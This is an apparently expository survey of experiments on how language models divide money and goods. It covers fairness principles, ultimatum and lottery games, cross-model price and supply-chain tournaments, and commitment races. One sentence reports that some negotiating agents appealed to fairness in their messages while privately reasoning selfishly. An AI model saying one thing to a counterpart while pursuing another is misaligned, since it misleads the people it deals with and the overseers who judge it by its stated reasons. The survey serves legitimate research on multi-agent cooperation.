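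An agent that only became kinder would accept less from the other side, so a higher minimum looks more like a concern for fairness. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, most models' offers and minimums did not seem to follow one idea of fairness. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that offers and minimums partly depend on the same internal features, at least in this model. It also means that anyone who controls the model's weights can make it less generous without retraining it.

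Because the study covers only one post-trained model, it can't show which stage of training created these features. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is public, and the Allen Institute for AI has post-trained it separately to make Tülu 3 8B. A researcher could therefore apply the same adjustment to the base model and both post-trained models. If offers and minimums changed in the same way in all three, the features would probably come from pretraining, since the two post-trained models share little else. The researcher would then have to repeat the procedure on another developer's base model. Features in different models don't match up one to one, so the researcher would have to compare how the offers and minimums change.

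## Divisions with more than one fair answer

Most of the bargaining evidence so far comes from games in which two players have equal claims to a sum of money. Even agents with different standards appear to agree to split it equally. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They call a game symmetric if every possible pair of payoffs, such as 70 and 30, is also possible with the players swapped. In such a game, every rule that treats the players alike recommends the same outcome, as long as the players can toss a coin that both can see.

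The rules give different answers when the parties' claims differ. Claims can differ because one party contributed more, as in the project where company A paid 60 per cent of the costs, or because one has a better outside option. Suppose A and B shared the costs equally, but A could earn 40 dollars elsewhere if the talks failed and B could earn nothing. Splitting the 100 dollars equally gives each company 50, but splitting only the 60 dollars that the deal adds gives A 70 and B 30, because A first gets the 40 dollars it could have earned elsewhere. If B needed 65 dollars to pay its staff, a rule based on need would give it at least that much.

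When people divide goods instead of money, they may also value the same item differently. Four principles then compete:

- **Equal payoffs:** the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible, with each share measured by its owner's valuation.
- **Freedom from envy:** nobody would rather have someone else's share.
- **Maximin:** the worst-off person gets as much as possible.
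- **Largest total:** the payoffs add up to as much as possible.

### A hundred lottery tickets

In 1982, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published an experiment with a conflict of this kind. Two players had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which was 20 dollars for one player and 5 dollars for the other. If they couldn't agree, neither won anything.

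| Principle | Tickets for the 20-dollar player | Tickets for the 5-dollar player | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 50 | 50 | $10.00 and $2.50 |
| Equal expected money | 20 | 80 | $4.00 and $4.00 |
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | $20.00 and $0.00 |

Equal chances is also the only division in which neither player would prefer the other's number of tickets. Maximin, measured in money, gives one player 20 tickets and the other 80.

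If each player claims the principle that favours it, one demands 50 tickets and the other 80, and the deal fails. Graded refusal would save fewer than half of these deals, because a 5-dollar player that considers 80 tickets fair would have to refuse an offer of 50 at least 60 per cent of the time.

Roth and Murnighan varied what the players knew. When the 5-dollar player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered around equal chances. When that player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared near chances of 20 and 80 percent. Two AI agents might likewise agree on an equal division until one learns how much more the other stands to gain.

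The game can also test for a self-serving standard. A tester asks one model for its demand in each role and adds the two demands. A model that always follows equal chances demands 50 and 50, and one that always follows equal money demands 20 and 80, for a total of 100 either way. A model that picks whichever principle gives it more demands 50 and 80, a total of 130, so two copies of it would fail to agree.

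### Self-serving judgments in people

People shift their idea of fairness in this way. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in 1995 using documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. Participants negotiated a settlement in pairs, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. Before negotiating, they wrote what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for an accurate guess. Plaintiffs gave higher figures than defendants who had read the same documents.

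Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the documents, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. This suggests that the participants' interests affected how they read the evidence, not just what they were willing to say in the negotiation.

A company's agent will usually know whose side it is on before it sees the details of a deal, because its standing instructions specify this. A tester could check whether the order matters for language models by also giving the same model the case first and the role second.

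### Which principles models choose

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 ten division problems from a questionnaire that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people. In each problem, two or three recipients placed different values on three to six goods, and three problems also included a little money. The goods could not be split, but a division could leave one out. Each model answered each problem 100 times, choosing the division it considered fairest. It acted as an outside planner in eight problems and as one of the recipients in the other two.

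In one problem, three recipients shared four goods. The division with equal payoffs gave each recipient goods they valued at 45 points. A second division gave them 48, 60 and 52 points, left nobody envious and had the highest minimum payoff. A third had the largest total but gave them 48, 20 and 97 points.

Among people, 33 per cent chose the first division, 28 per cent the second and 8 per cent the third. GPT-4o chose equal payoffs once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often chose the second division, and Llama 3 70B most often chose the third. Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose a version of the second that left out one good.

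Even models that choose the same division most often would not reliably choose it in the same meeting. Claude chose the second division 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 43 per cent. If each had answered independently, both would have chosen it in about a quarter of their meetings.

The next table shows how often people and models satisfied each principle across all ten problems. One division can satisfy several principles, so the rows don't add up to 100.

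| | Equal payoffs | Freedom from envy | Maximin | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 38.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5% | 25.8% | 13.6% | 36.2% |

All the models rarely chose equal payoffs, but they differed on other principles. Llama chose the largest total payoff about twice as often as Claude or Gemini did, and Claude chose envy-free divisions about twice as often as Llama did.

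Some of these choices may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a principle. According to their explanations, the models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly. This shortcut tends to produce a large total payoff or an envy-free division, but rarely equal payoffs, which require comparing whole bundles. The models also made wrong comparisons and misused definitions in their explanations.

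### Proposing a division and picking one

Hosseini and Khanna removed much of the arithmetic by listing four or five possible divisions and asking the models to pick the fairest. GPT-4o and Claude then picked equal payoffs more than 80 per cent of the time in the problem with the three recipients. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked equal payoffs in any of the five problems tested this way.

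Another list contained only unequal divisions, with gaps of 20 to 72 points between the best-off and worst-off recipient. GPT-4o picked the smallest gap in 89 per cent of its answers and Claude in 73 per cent. Gemini picked the largest gap in 93 per cent and Llama in 73 per cent. These models therefore disagreed more when they only had to compare finished divisions, so calculation errors can't explain all of their disagreement.

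GPT-4o and Claude propose divisions by one principle and judge them by another. This is itself a problem for bargaining, because an agent that does this may reject a division it would have proposed.

Requiring answers in a fixed, machine-readable format also changed the most frequent division in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude.

The four models agreed most when the prompt did not mention fairness. Hosseini and Khanna replaced "fairest" with "most desirable", or just asked for an allocation. In the three problems where a single division had the largest total, all four models then chose that division most often. Defaulting to the largest total would be a shared standard of a kind, but a poor one for agents with opposed interests. In the lottery game, for example, it would give the 5-dollar player nothing.

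Companies also could not easily fix the problem by giving their agents the same principle in the prompt. When told that it cared about equal payoffs, GPT-4o produced them only about 17 per cent of the time, and the other models did much worse. When the principle was to maximise the total payoff, all four models followed it in most of their answers.

An older experiment found a different preference. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people and language models to pick the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one example, the first proposal saved one group 51 dollars per medical visit and the other two 1 dollar each. The second saved the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third saved each of them 51. The second has the largest total (203 dollars, against 153 for the third), but the third has by far the largest product of the three groups'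 savings, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises.

When the two rules gave different answers, people who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the largest product 54 per cent of the time and the one with the largest total 17 per cent. GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly. But in the simpler set of problems, GPT-4 often failed to choose the proposal that was best under both rules, so it was probably not applying either rule consistently. The smaller models mostly chose almost at random.

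### Reversing the roles

Hosseini and Khanna also checked whether a model's choice changed when it had a stake in the outcome. They had four models decide two of the problems as one recipient and then as another, which gives 16 comparisons with the models' choices as outsiders.

The results do not show a consistent bias. Based on each model's most frequent division, the model gave itself more in three comparisons, less in four and about the same in nine. Gemini raised its payoff from 52 points to 97 in one role, while Claude cut its payoff from 60 to 40 in another. Llama was the most consistent. In one problem, it chose the division with the largest total 98 times out of 100 in both roles, although this gave it 20 points in one role and 97 in the other.

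Llama's answers in that test seem to follow a principle regardless of self-interest. Two copies of Llama would have made compatible claims, but two copies of Gemini would not. However, the test was mild because the model decided for everyone, nobody could refuse, and no company had told it to get a good deal.

People showed no significant bias in the same test either, but participants in the lawsuit experiment, who were negotiating against someone, were clearly biased. A model that stays impartial as a planner could therefore still become self-serving as a negotiator. A better test would run the lottery game with the model in each role and a company's instructions in the prompt.

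### Accepting one's own share

A responder has to decide whether its own share is good enough, and this task is closer to bargaining than planning is. In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues audited these judgments in seven models. Each problem divided ten items among four pirates, and the model played one of the pirates and judged the bundle it had received. The questions matched those that 150 people had already answered, which gave about 1,500 judgments for each model.

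Every model answered five versions of the question, one that showed only its own bundle and four that showed all the bundles. One wording asked whether the share was acceptable. Another asked whether the model wanted to keep its bundle or swap with another pirate, and keeping the bundle counted as acceptance. The table shows the percentage of bundles that people and models accepted.

| | Only own bundle shown | All bundles shown | "Acceptable?" | Keep or swap |
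|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 43% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% | 43% | 27% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

The first column contains some of the best evidence of a common standard outside plain money splits. It covers three kinds of bundle. One kind was worth at least a quarter of the total to its owner, which is a proportional share among four people. The other two were worth less than a quarter but met weaker guarantees. If the three kinds were equally common, a model that accepted only proportional bundles would accept about a third of the total. Five of the seven models accepted between 33 and 36 per cent.

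The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek 70B and Phi-4 supports this interpretation. Han and colleagues had another model label the main criterion in it. When the models were shown only their own bundle, that criterion was the proportional share in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. But DeepSeek 70B accepted 77 per cent of the bundles and Phi-4 only 36 per cent, so models whose reasoning uses the same criterion can still apply it very differently.

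Showing all the bundles made the models differ more. Phi-4 and Gemma accepted far more often than before, while DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted less often. These three, the strongest reasoners of the seven, often turned down a proportional share when they could see a bundle they would have preferred. They come from three different developers, and their acceptance rates in this version were within five percentage points of each other.

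The models also applied different criteria to different questions. When the three models with labelled reasoning had to choose between keeping their bundle and swapping it, they mostly considered only their own payoff, except when they preferred no one else's bundle to their own. When they judged whether a share was acceptable, they leaned towards proportionality if they knew only their own valuations, and towards freedom from envy if they also knew how the others valued the bundles. Two agents that share these habits could still apply different standards if their companies framed the decision differently.

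Most models accepted envy-free bundles more often than people did and all other kinds less often. Two agents that share such a strict standard may agree about what is fair and still reach no deal. For example, if both want the same machine and neither can pay the other, whoever doesn't get it will envy the one who does. Two agents that refuse any division that leaves them envious will therefore leave the machine unused. Han and colleagues warn that strict models may block deals that the people they represent would have accepted.

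All the models took at least 80 per cent of the opportunities for swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. The models differed more over swaps that helped them but left another pirate worse off. Phi-4 and both Gemini models made these significantly more often than people did. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, although a substantial share of people did.

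Neither Han and colleagues nor Hosseini and Khanna included a case in which someone had a claim based on need or on a larger contribution. Their results therefore show that models can disagree about how to treat different valuations, but not how models would settle the dispute between companies A and B over unequal costs.

### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues trained small learning programs separately and then paired them to see what happens when agents with different standards meet. In one game, a repeated version of "Bach or Stravinsky", two players each chose a concert and got nothing unless they chose the same one. One concert had the larger total payoff, and the other was better for the worse-off player.

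One training method, which resembled tit for tat, taught an agent to cooperate by maximising a chosen measure of the two players' welfare and to punish a partner that cheated. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. Agents did slightly worse with a separately trained partner that used the same measure than with the partner they had trained with, and much worse when the new partner used a different measure.

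They failed for two reasons. In the concert game, the agents kept choosing different concerts because they had no way to change their own standard in response to the other's choice, though they did not treat that choice as cheating. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's different but reasonable idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

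A second method taught each agent to account for how its partner was learning, without giving it an explicit measure of welfare. Agents trained this way cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even with partners from other training runs. In the concert game, separate runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Sharing a training method was therefore not enough to produce a common standard. However, these agents did not learn from human text, which might give language models a common starting point.

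Stastny and colleagues then made the tit-for-tat agents norm-adaptive, or able to switch between standards. Each agent had a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seemed to be following a different standard that was also on the list, the agent picked again at random instead of punishing. The agents then came close to the best results available in the concert game and failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. Making just one of the two agents adaptive also helped in both games. If both agents accept the same two standards and both pick again after every clash, they have an even chance of matching each time, so the chance that they still clash after five new picks is about 3 per cent.

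But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either standard will follow the inequality-averse one whenever it meets a partner that accepts nothing else. If that standard favours the partner, the partner gains by refusing to adapt. If the flexible agent picks its own favourite more often, it is exploited less but is more likely to clash with a partner that does the same.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off has a mathematical basis. Suppose that player 1 follows standard $w$ and player 2 follows $w'$, and that each standard is an equilibrium when both players follow it. Write $V_1(w,w')$ for player 1's payoff when they clash. Player 2's policy is the one it would use if both followed $w'$, and player 1's best reply to that policy is to follow $w'$ too. Player 1 therefore cannot do better by following $w$, and the same reasoning applies to player 2:

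$$V_1(w,w') \le V_1(w',w'), \qquad V_2(w,w') \le V_2(w,w).$$

In the lottery game, the 20-dollar player might follow equal chances while the 5-dollar player follows equal money. The 20-dollar player can then get at most 20 tickets, its share under equal money, and the 5-dollar player can get at most 50, its share under equal chances. At least 30 of the 100 tickets go to waste. Armstrong's rule, which gives each player what the other thinks it deserves, also wastes 30. Agents that punish each other could lose far more.

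An agent can waste fewer tickets only by accepting less than its own standard requires. Its partner then gains by demanding more, and this incentive drives a standard-setting race.

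## What happens when different models bargain with each other

Different language models usually reach a deal when they bargain, though a deal does not show that they agree about what is fair. In one large tournament from 2026, pairs of different models failed to reach a deal about 6.5 per cent of the time. In another from the same year, they always reached one. The small learning agents that Stastny and colleagues trained did much worse when their standards differed.

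In the demand game, two agents with 100 dollars to divide can avoid a clash in three ways. Both may ask for 50 because they share a standard. One may ask for 60 while the other gives way and asks for 40. Or both may ask for too little, say 40 each. Only a shared standard that both agents hold to can meet the pass mark. In the other two cases, a company has a reason to send a tougher agent next time.

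The tournaments mostly show one side conceding, and an experiment with older models shows both sides asking for too little. None of these results establishes that the models share a fairness standard.

### The limits of self-play

Many bargaining experiments use self-play, in which a model bargains with a copy of itself. This can make agreement look more secure than it is, because a model that never makes low offers never receives one from its copy. For example, two models might both offer 50 dollars out of 100, but one would refuse anything below 50 while the other would accept a single dollar. Both would split the money evenly with their own copies, so their self-play results would be identical. The difference would appear only if another model offered them less, such as 30 dollars.

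*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* originally had small, publicly available models play an ultimatum game over 100 points against copies of themselves. In one version, a responder that refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder that cares only about points should then refuse anything below 40, while one that copies the usual human pattern would refuse only offers below about a third. The two behave differently only when the offer is between 30 and 40 points. Seven of the nine models never received such an offer from their copies, so the game could not show whether those seven were calculating their payoffs or repeating the human pattern from memory.

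Copies can also agree because they share an accidental habit. Another test in the same benchmark paper paired 24 copies of a model at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list of ten. With five of the models, the copies matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each copy saw the list in a different order, the copies took 75 to 129 interactions to settle on a common name, compared with 50 when the order was the same, which was the fewest at which the test could register a convention. Two companies' agents will rarely see identical prompts, so they can't rely on a cue like list order.

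To remedy this, a tester first shows every responder the same full range of offers, regardless of what that model would offer as proposer, to find out which offers it refuses. The tester then pairs every model with itself and with every other model in both roles, which is called cross-play. Five models make 25 pairings, and twelve make 144. Both roles matter because two models may reach agreement when one of them proposes but not when the other does.

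### What fixed offers revealed

The benchmark's later version gave its twelve models nine fixed offers, ranging from 10 to 50 points. The table compares how seven models responded in the ordinary game, where a responder who refuses gets nothing, with what they offered as proposers.

| Model | Average offer | Response to fixed offers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | Threshold at 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | Threshold at 33 |
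| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | Threshold at 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | Threshold at 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | Accepts every offer |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | Refuses almost every offer |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | Refuses almost every offer |

The benchmark never paired different models, so we can only predict how they would bargain with each other. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral would each probably accept an offer as large as the one it makes. If the two were paired, Qwen would probably accept Mistral's offer of 51, which is well above Qwen's threshold, but Mistral would probably reject Qwen's offer of 40, which is below Mistral's threshold.

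Models that made similar offers did not respond to offers alike. Seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51 points on average, three offered about 20, one offered 40 and one offered 60. These offers alone look like fairly good evidence for a common standard, but the models that offered about half differed in what they would accept. Qwen3-14B had a threshold of 25, Mistral had one of 50, and Qwen1.5-7B turned down almost everything, including an equal split.

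A proposer's average offer depended far more on which model it was than on chance. Average offers in the benchmark ranged from 20 to 60 points, with a standard deviation across models of about 13.5. Across repeated runs with the same model, the standard deviation was never more than 5. Each run's result was an average over 50 games, so individual offers may have varied more.

The responders' thresholds were less orderly. When responders got 40 points for refusing, every threshold should have risen to about 40 or stayed above it. Only one model behaved this way, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the only one of the twelve trained in reasoning. It refused offers of 37 or less more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10, although refusing had become more profitable. Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37 points when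 it could have had 40 by refusing.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* concludes that a threshold is evidence of anything like a preference only if it moves with the payoffs. That seems too strict for Mistral, whose threshold went from 50 to 45, because a responder that considers half fair should refuse most unequal offers in both versions. For most of the other models, though, it is hard to find a rule that a bargaining partner could learn and rely on. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may be more consistent.

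### How often mixed pairs fail

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had stronger models haggle over the prices of consumer goods. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The buyer was told the most it could pay and the seller the least it could take, but neither was told the other's limit.

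For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. For example, if the seller's limit is 60 dollars and the buyer's is 100, they have 40 dollars of gains to split, and a price of 80 splits them equally. The rates and shares below come from these 400 products unless stated otherwise.

Copies of the same model agreed in 95.4 per cent of these negotiations, and different models agreed in 93.5 per cent. Each model bought and sold equally often in both groups, so the gap does not come from a different mix of models. Self-play therefore slightly overstated how often the models agree. Agreement varied much more between particular pairs, from 83 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same developer, to 99 per cent when o3 bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

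Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found even fewer failures in a simulated supply chain. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether customer demand was high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agreed with their own copies 98.9 per cent of the time. Liang and Xu then paired the strongest model from each developer with the other two, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. Those three models had also always agreed with their own copies, so mixing developers did not improve the agreement rate.

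A high agreement rate can include deals that an agent should have refused. Bergemann and colleagues also included 200 products on which no price could benefit both sides. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 per cent. In the supply-chain negotiations, 36 per cent of GPT-4o mini's negotiations with itself ended in a contract expected to lose money for one side. The three strongest models never made such a contract with their own copies.

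### Who gives way

An equal split in self-play can easily be mistaken for a norm of equal division. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, the seller received 51.5 per cent of the gains and the buyer 48.5. But when DeepSeek bought from o3, it received only 22.5 per cent, though the two still reached a deal in 91.5 per cent of their negotiations. When it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it kept 63.5 per cent. The near-equal split in self-play seems to have arisen because DeepSeek faced an equally strong opponent.

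Sellers usually did better than buyers, partly because they named the first price. Averaging each model's share over both roles cancels out that advantage. On average, o3 received 62 per cent of the gains from its completed deals, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59, GPT-4.1 46, DeepSeek-V3 42 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41. Equal splits in every deal would have given each model 50 per cent.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fastest concessions of the five models but had the lowest agreement rate, at 86.4 per cent. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller and closed 95.6 per cent of its deals. Because o3 came down from its opening price, its success doesn't show how these models would respond to a fixed demand.

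A training experiment suggests that agents reach fewer deals when one side becomes less willing to concede. Bergemann and colleagues trained a 14B version of Qwen3 to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the trained model won a larger share of the gains, but its rate of agreement fell from 97 to 49 per cent. The researchers then trained it further with a reward that counted its bargaining result only if it closed a deal. Its rate of agreement rose to 99 per cent, and its share fell back to about 40 per cent, close to where it had started. The low rate of failure in the main tournament may therefore depend on at least one side conceding readily.

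The three strongest models in the supply-chain study also divided the gains differently when bargaining with other models than with copies of themselves. The last column of the table averages the two columns before it.

| Model | Buyer's share in self-play | Share when buying from the other two | Share when selling to the other two | Average over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% | 57% |
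| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% | 44% |

When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer received 91 per cent of the gains, partly because Qwen was a weak seller. Against the other two models, Qwen received 60 per cent as a buyer and only 27 per cent as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro split the gains almost equally with itself but won the largest share against the others. Liang and Xu link Gemini's success against other models to its opening offers, which claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the gains. In self-play, both sides opened this aggressively, so the advantage cancelled out.

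The best sign that models share a tendency towards equal division comes from negotiations in which one side was more patient than the other. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's profit lost value with delay. When the buyer was much more patient, theory predicted that the buyer would receive about 91 per cent of the gains, but buyers in mixed pairs received 81 per cent. When the seller was much more patient, theory predicted 13 per cent for the buyer, and buyers received 46 per cent. When each of the nine models bargained with itself, the splits were also closer to equal than theory predicted. A preference for equal shares would have this effect, but so would giving too little weight to patience, and an 81 per cent share is still far from equal.

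The agents' statements about fairness were also an unreliable guide. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and found that some agents appealed to fairness while privately reasoning selfishly.

### Whether each developer has its own style

Liang and Xu argue that the identity of a model's developer is a better predictor of who gains from a negotiation than the model's general ability. In self-play, buyers averaged 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language alone does not explain the differences.

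With three models per developer, this is weak evidence for a company-wide style. The buyer's share ranged from 53 to 91 per cent across Alibaba's models, which overlaps with Google's range of 44 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.2 received 52 per cent of the gains when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini received only 35 per cent when it bought from GPT-5.2. That 17-point difference between two models from the same developer is close to the largest that Liang and Xu found when they swapped roles between developers, where the differences ranged from 7 to 18 points.

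The two strongest bargainers in the price tournament, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers but performed more like each other than like other models from their own developers. As buyers, o3 received 47 per cent of the gains and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45, compared with 34 for GPT-4.1 and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Individual models have bargaining habits that persist across opponents. A company can't infer those habits from who developed the model, and the results from Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro show that it can't infer them from self-play either.

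### When both sides ask for too little

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people in a trading game. Groups of three started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Players took turns to propose a swap, and either of the others could accept it.

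People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. A lopsided swap can be profitable if the chips have different values, but many of the models' proposals earned them very little or lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted the proposals. Despite trading differently, GPT-4o's groups and the human groups achieved similar shares of the highest possible total gain in the version with three colours, at 62 and 59 per cent respectively.

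A third kind of player was a Bayesian agent, a program that estimates the other players' values from their past responses and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain. These agents asked for more chips than they gave. The other players often refused, but the groups still achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain.

Qian and colleagues never mixed the three kinds of player, so the models made their generous offers only to equally generous partners. A Bayesian agent would have accepted those offers, because it accepts any swap that benefits it. Affonso's cross-play results also include low demands. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the opening demands of o3 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that some newer models ask for much more.

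### Fairness and bargaining skill

Haggling over prices tests more than fairness, because an agent can't insist on half of the gains if it doesn't know how large they are. Suppose a buyer can pay up to 100 dollars and agrees on 90. The buyer has received half of the gains if the seller's limit was 80, but only one eighth if it was 20, and the buyer can't tell which. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have accepted 22.5 per cent of the gains from o3 without knowing that it was getting less than half. Models with the same idea of fairness would still get different results if one was better at guessing the other's limit or hiding its own.

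Private limits also cause failures unrelated to fairness. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two sides' limits are private and may or may not leave room for a deal, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. The Bayesian agents, for example, have no fairness standard and accept anything profitable, but they still refused many of each other's proposals. Some of the deals that failed in the price tournament would probably have failed even if all five models had agreed about what was fair.

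The agents had more information in the supply-chain negotiations, where both knew the costs, the retail price and each other's patience. But the seller did not know the buyer's demand, and the buyer had to estimate its profit from uncertain sales. A weak result could come from poor arithmetic as easily as from a willingness to accept less than half.

A tester could separate skill from fairness by repeating the price tournament and showing each side the other's limit. If o3's advantage disappeared, it probably came from handling hidden information better than the other models. If DeepSeek-V3 could see the total gains and still accepted less than a quarter of them, it would be knowingly taking the smaller share.

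## Whether a shared standard survives commitment and the pursuit of profit

A shared fairness prior could prevent a race even among agents that care only about money. Suppose companies A and B must each fix their agent's demand before learning anything about the other's. If both agents learned from text in which half is the obvious way to divide 100 dollars, each company can guess that the other's agent will demand 50, which makes 50 its own best demand. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point, meaning an option people pick because they expect others to pick it.

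The best argument for relying on common training is that a commitment race rewards whoever commits earliest, and pretraining comes before any commitment a company can make. If every company then rushed to commit its agent to an even split, the rush would do no harm.

Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect such agents to be firm as well. An AI system will not start out deciding purely by calculating consequences, as the agents described in *The Commitment Races problem* do, unless someone builds it that way. Human cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding bullies, and AI systems can learn these ideas from the historical record. The more agents adopt these ideas, the less there is to gain from bullying.

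### When one side commits in the open

The argument is that half is the obvious split, that each agent expects the other to see this, and that a demand for more than half therefore fails. All three steps become doubtful if A fixes its agent's demand at 60 dollars and B's agent can see that A has done so.

Half is still the obvious split, but B's agent can no longer get it. B's agent can see A's demand, so it doesn't need to guess what A will do, and the demand fails only if B's agent refuses it. The focal point gives B's agent no reason to refuse, because half was its best demand only while it expected A's agent to ask for half.

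So agents have to learn from common text both what share to ask for and to reject smaller offers, even when they lose by doing so. Models do not always learn both. Qwen3-14B, for example, offered half as a proposer but would accept as little as a quarter as a responder.

### What a company gains by replacing the default

Suppose every model has the same default, which is to ask for half but yield to a visible commitment. Each company can keep the default or replace it with a fixed demand for $d$ dollars, where $d$ is more than 50. A fixed demand earns $d$ against a default agent and nothing against another fixed demand. A default agent earns 50 against another default agent and $100-d$ against a fixed demand. If a fraction $h$ of companies use the fixed demand, the two choices pay equally well when

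$$50(1-h) + (100-d)h = d(1-h), \quad\text{that is,}\quad h = \frac{d-50}{50}.$$

When the fixed demand is 60, one company in five ends up using it, demands clash in 4 per cent of meetings, and companies earn 48 dollars on average. When it is 90, four companies in five end up using it, demands clash in 64 per cent of meetings, and average earnings fall to 18 dollars. Every company in this example started with an agent that favoured an equal split. Earnings fall because these agents are ready to yield. If the default agents followed graded refusal instead, no company would gain by being the first to use a fixed demand.

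A shared standard can make agents easier to exploit. Suppose a proposer is splitting 100 dollars, and responders' acceptance thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 50 dollars. Half of the responders accept an offer of 30, so that offer earns the proposer only 35 dollars on average. The proposer does best by offering 50, which every responder accepts. If common training instead gives every responder a threshold of 30, the same as the old average, a proposer that knows this offers 30 and keeps 70.

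Company A could find that threshold without inside information. If it knew which model B's agent used, it could rent the same model and test different offers, although B's private instructions might make its agent respond differently. Graded refusal is less vulnerable to this testing because it works best when the other side knows about it in advance.

A proposer can also learn during the negotiation how much the other side will concede. In Bergemann and colleagues' price tournament, o3 as a seller won 88 per cent of the gains against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, and 68 per cent against a copy of itself.

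### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto doubts that better reasoning would make the race go away. He considers "updateless" agents, which choose a policy in advance and respond to new information only in ways that looked best from their starting beliefs. Such an agent has to decide beforehand whether a rival's commitment may change its own demand. Allowing this avoids a clash but lets rivals exploit the agent, while ruling it out preserves the agent's bargaining power but risks leaving it with nothing.

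Soto argues that the right choice depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and that no rule works for all of them. An agent will consider an aggressive commitment a good bet if it starts by assuming that most rivals give way, but not if it assumes that most stand firm.

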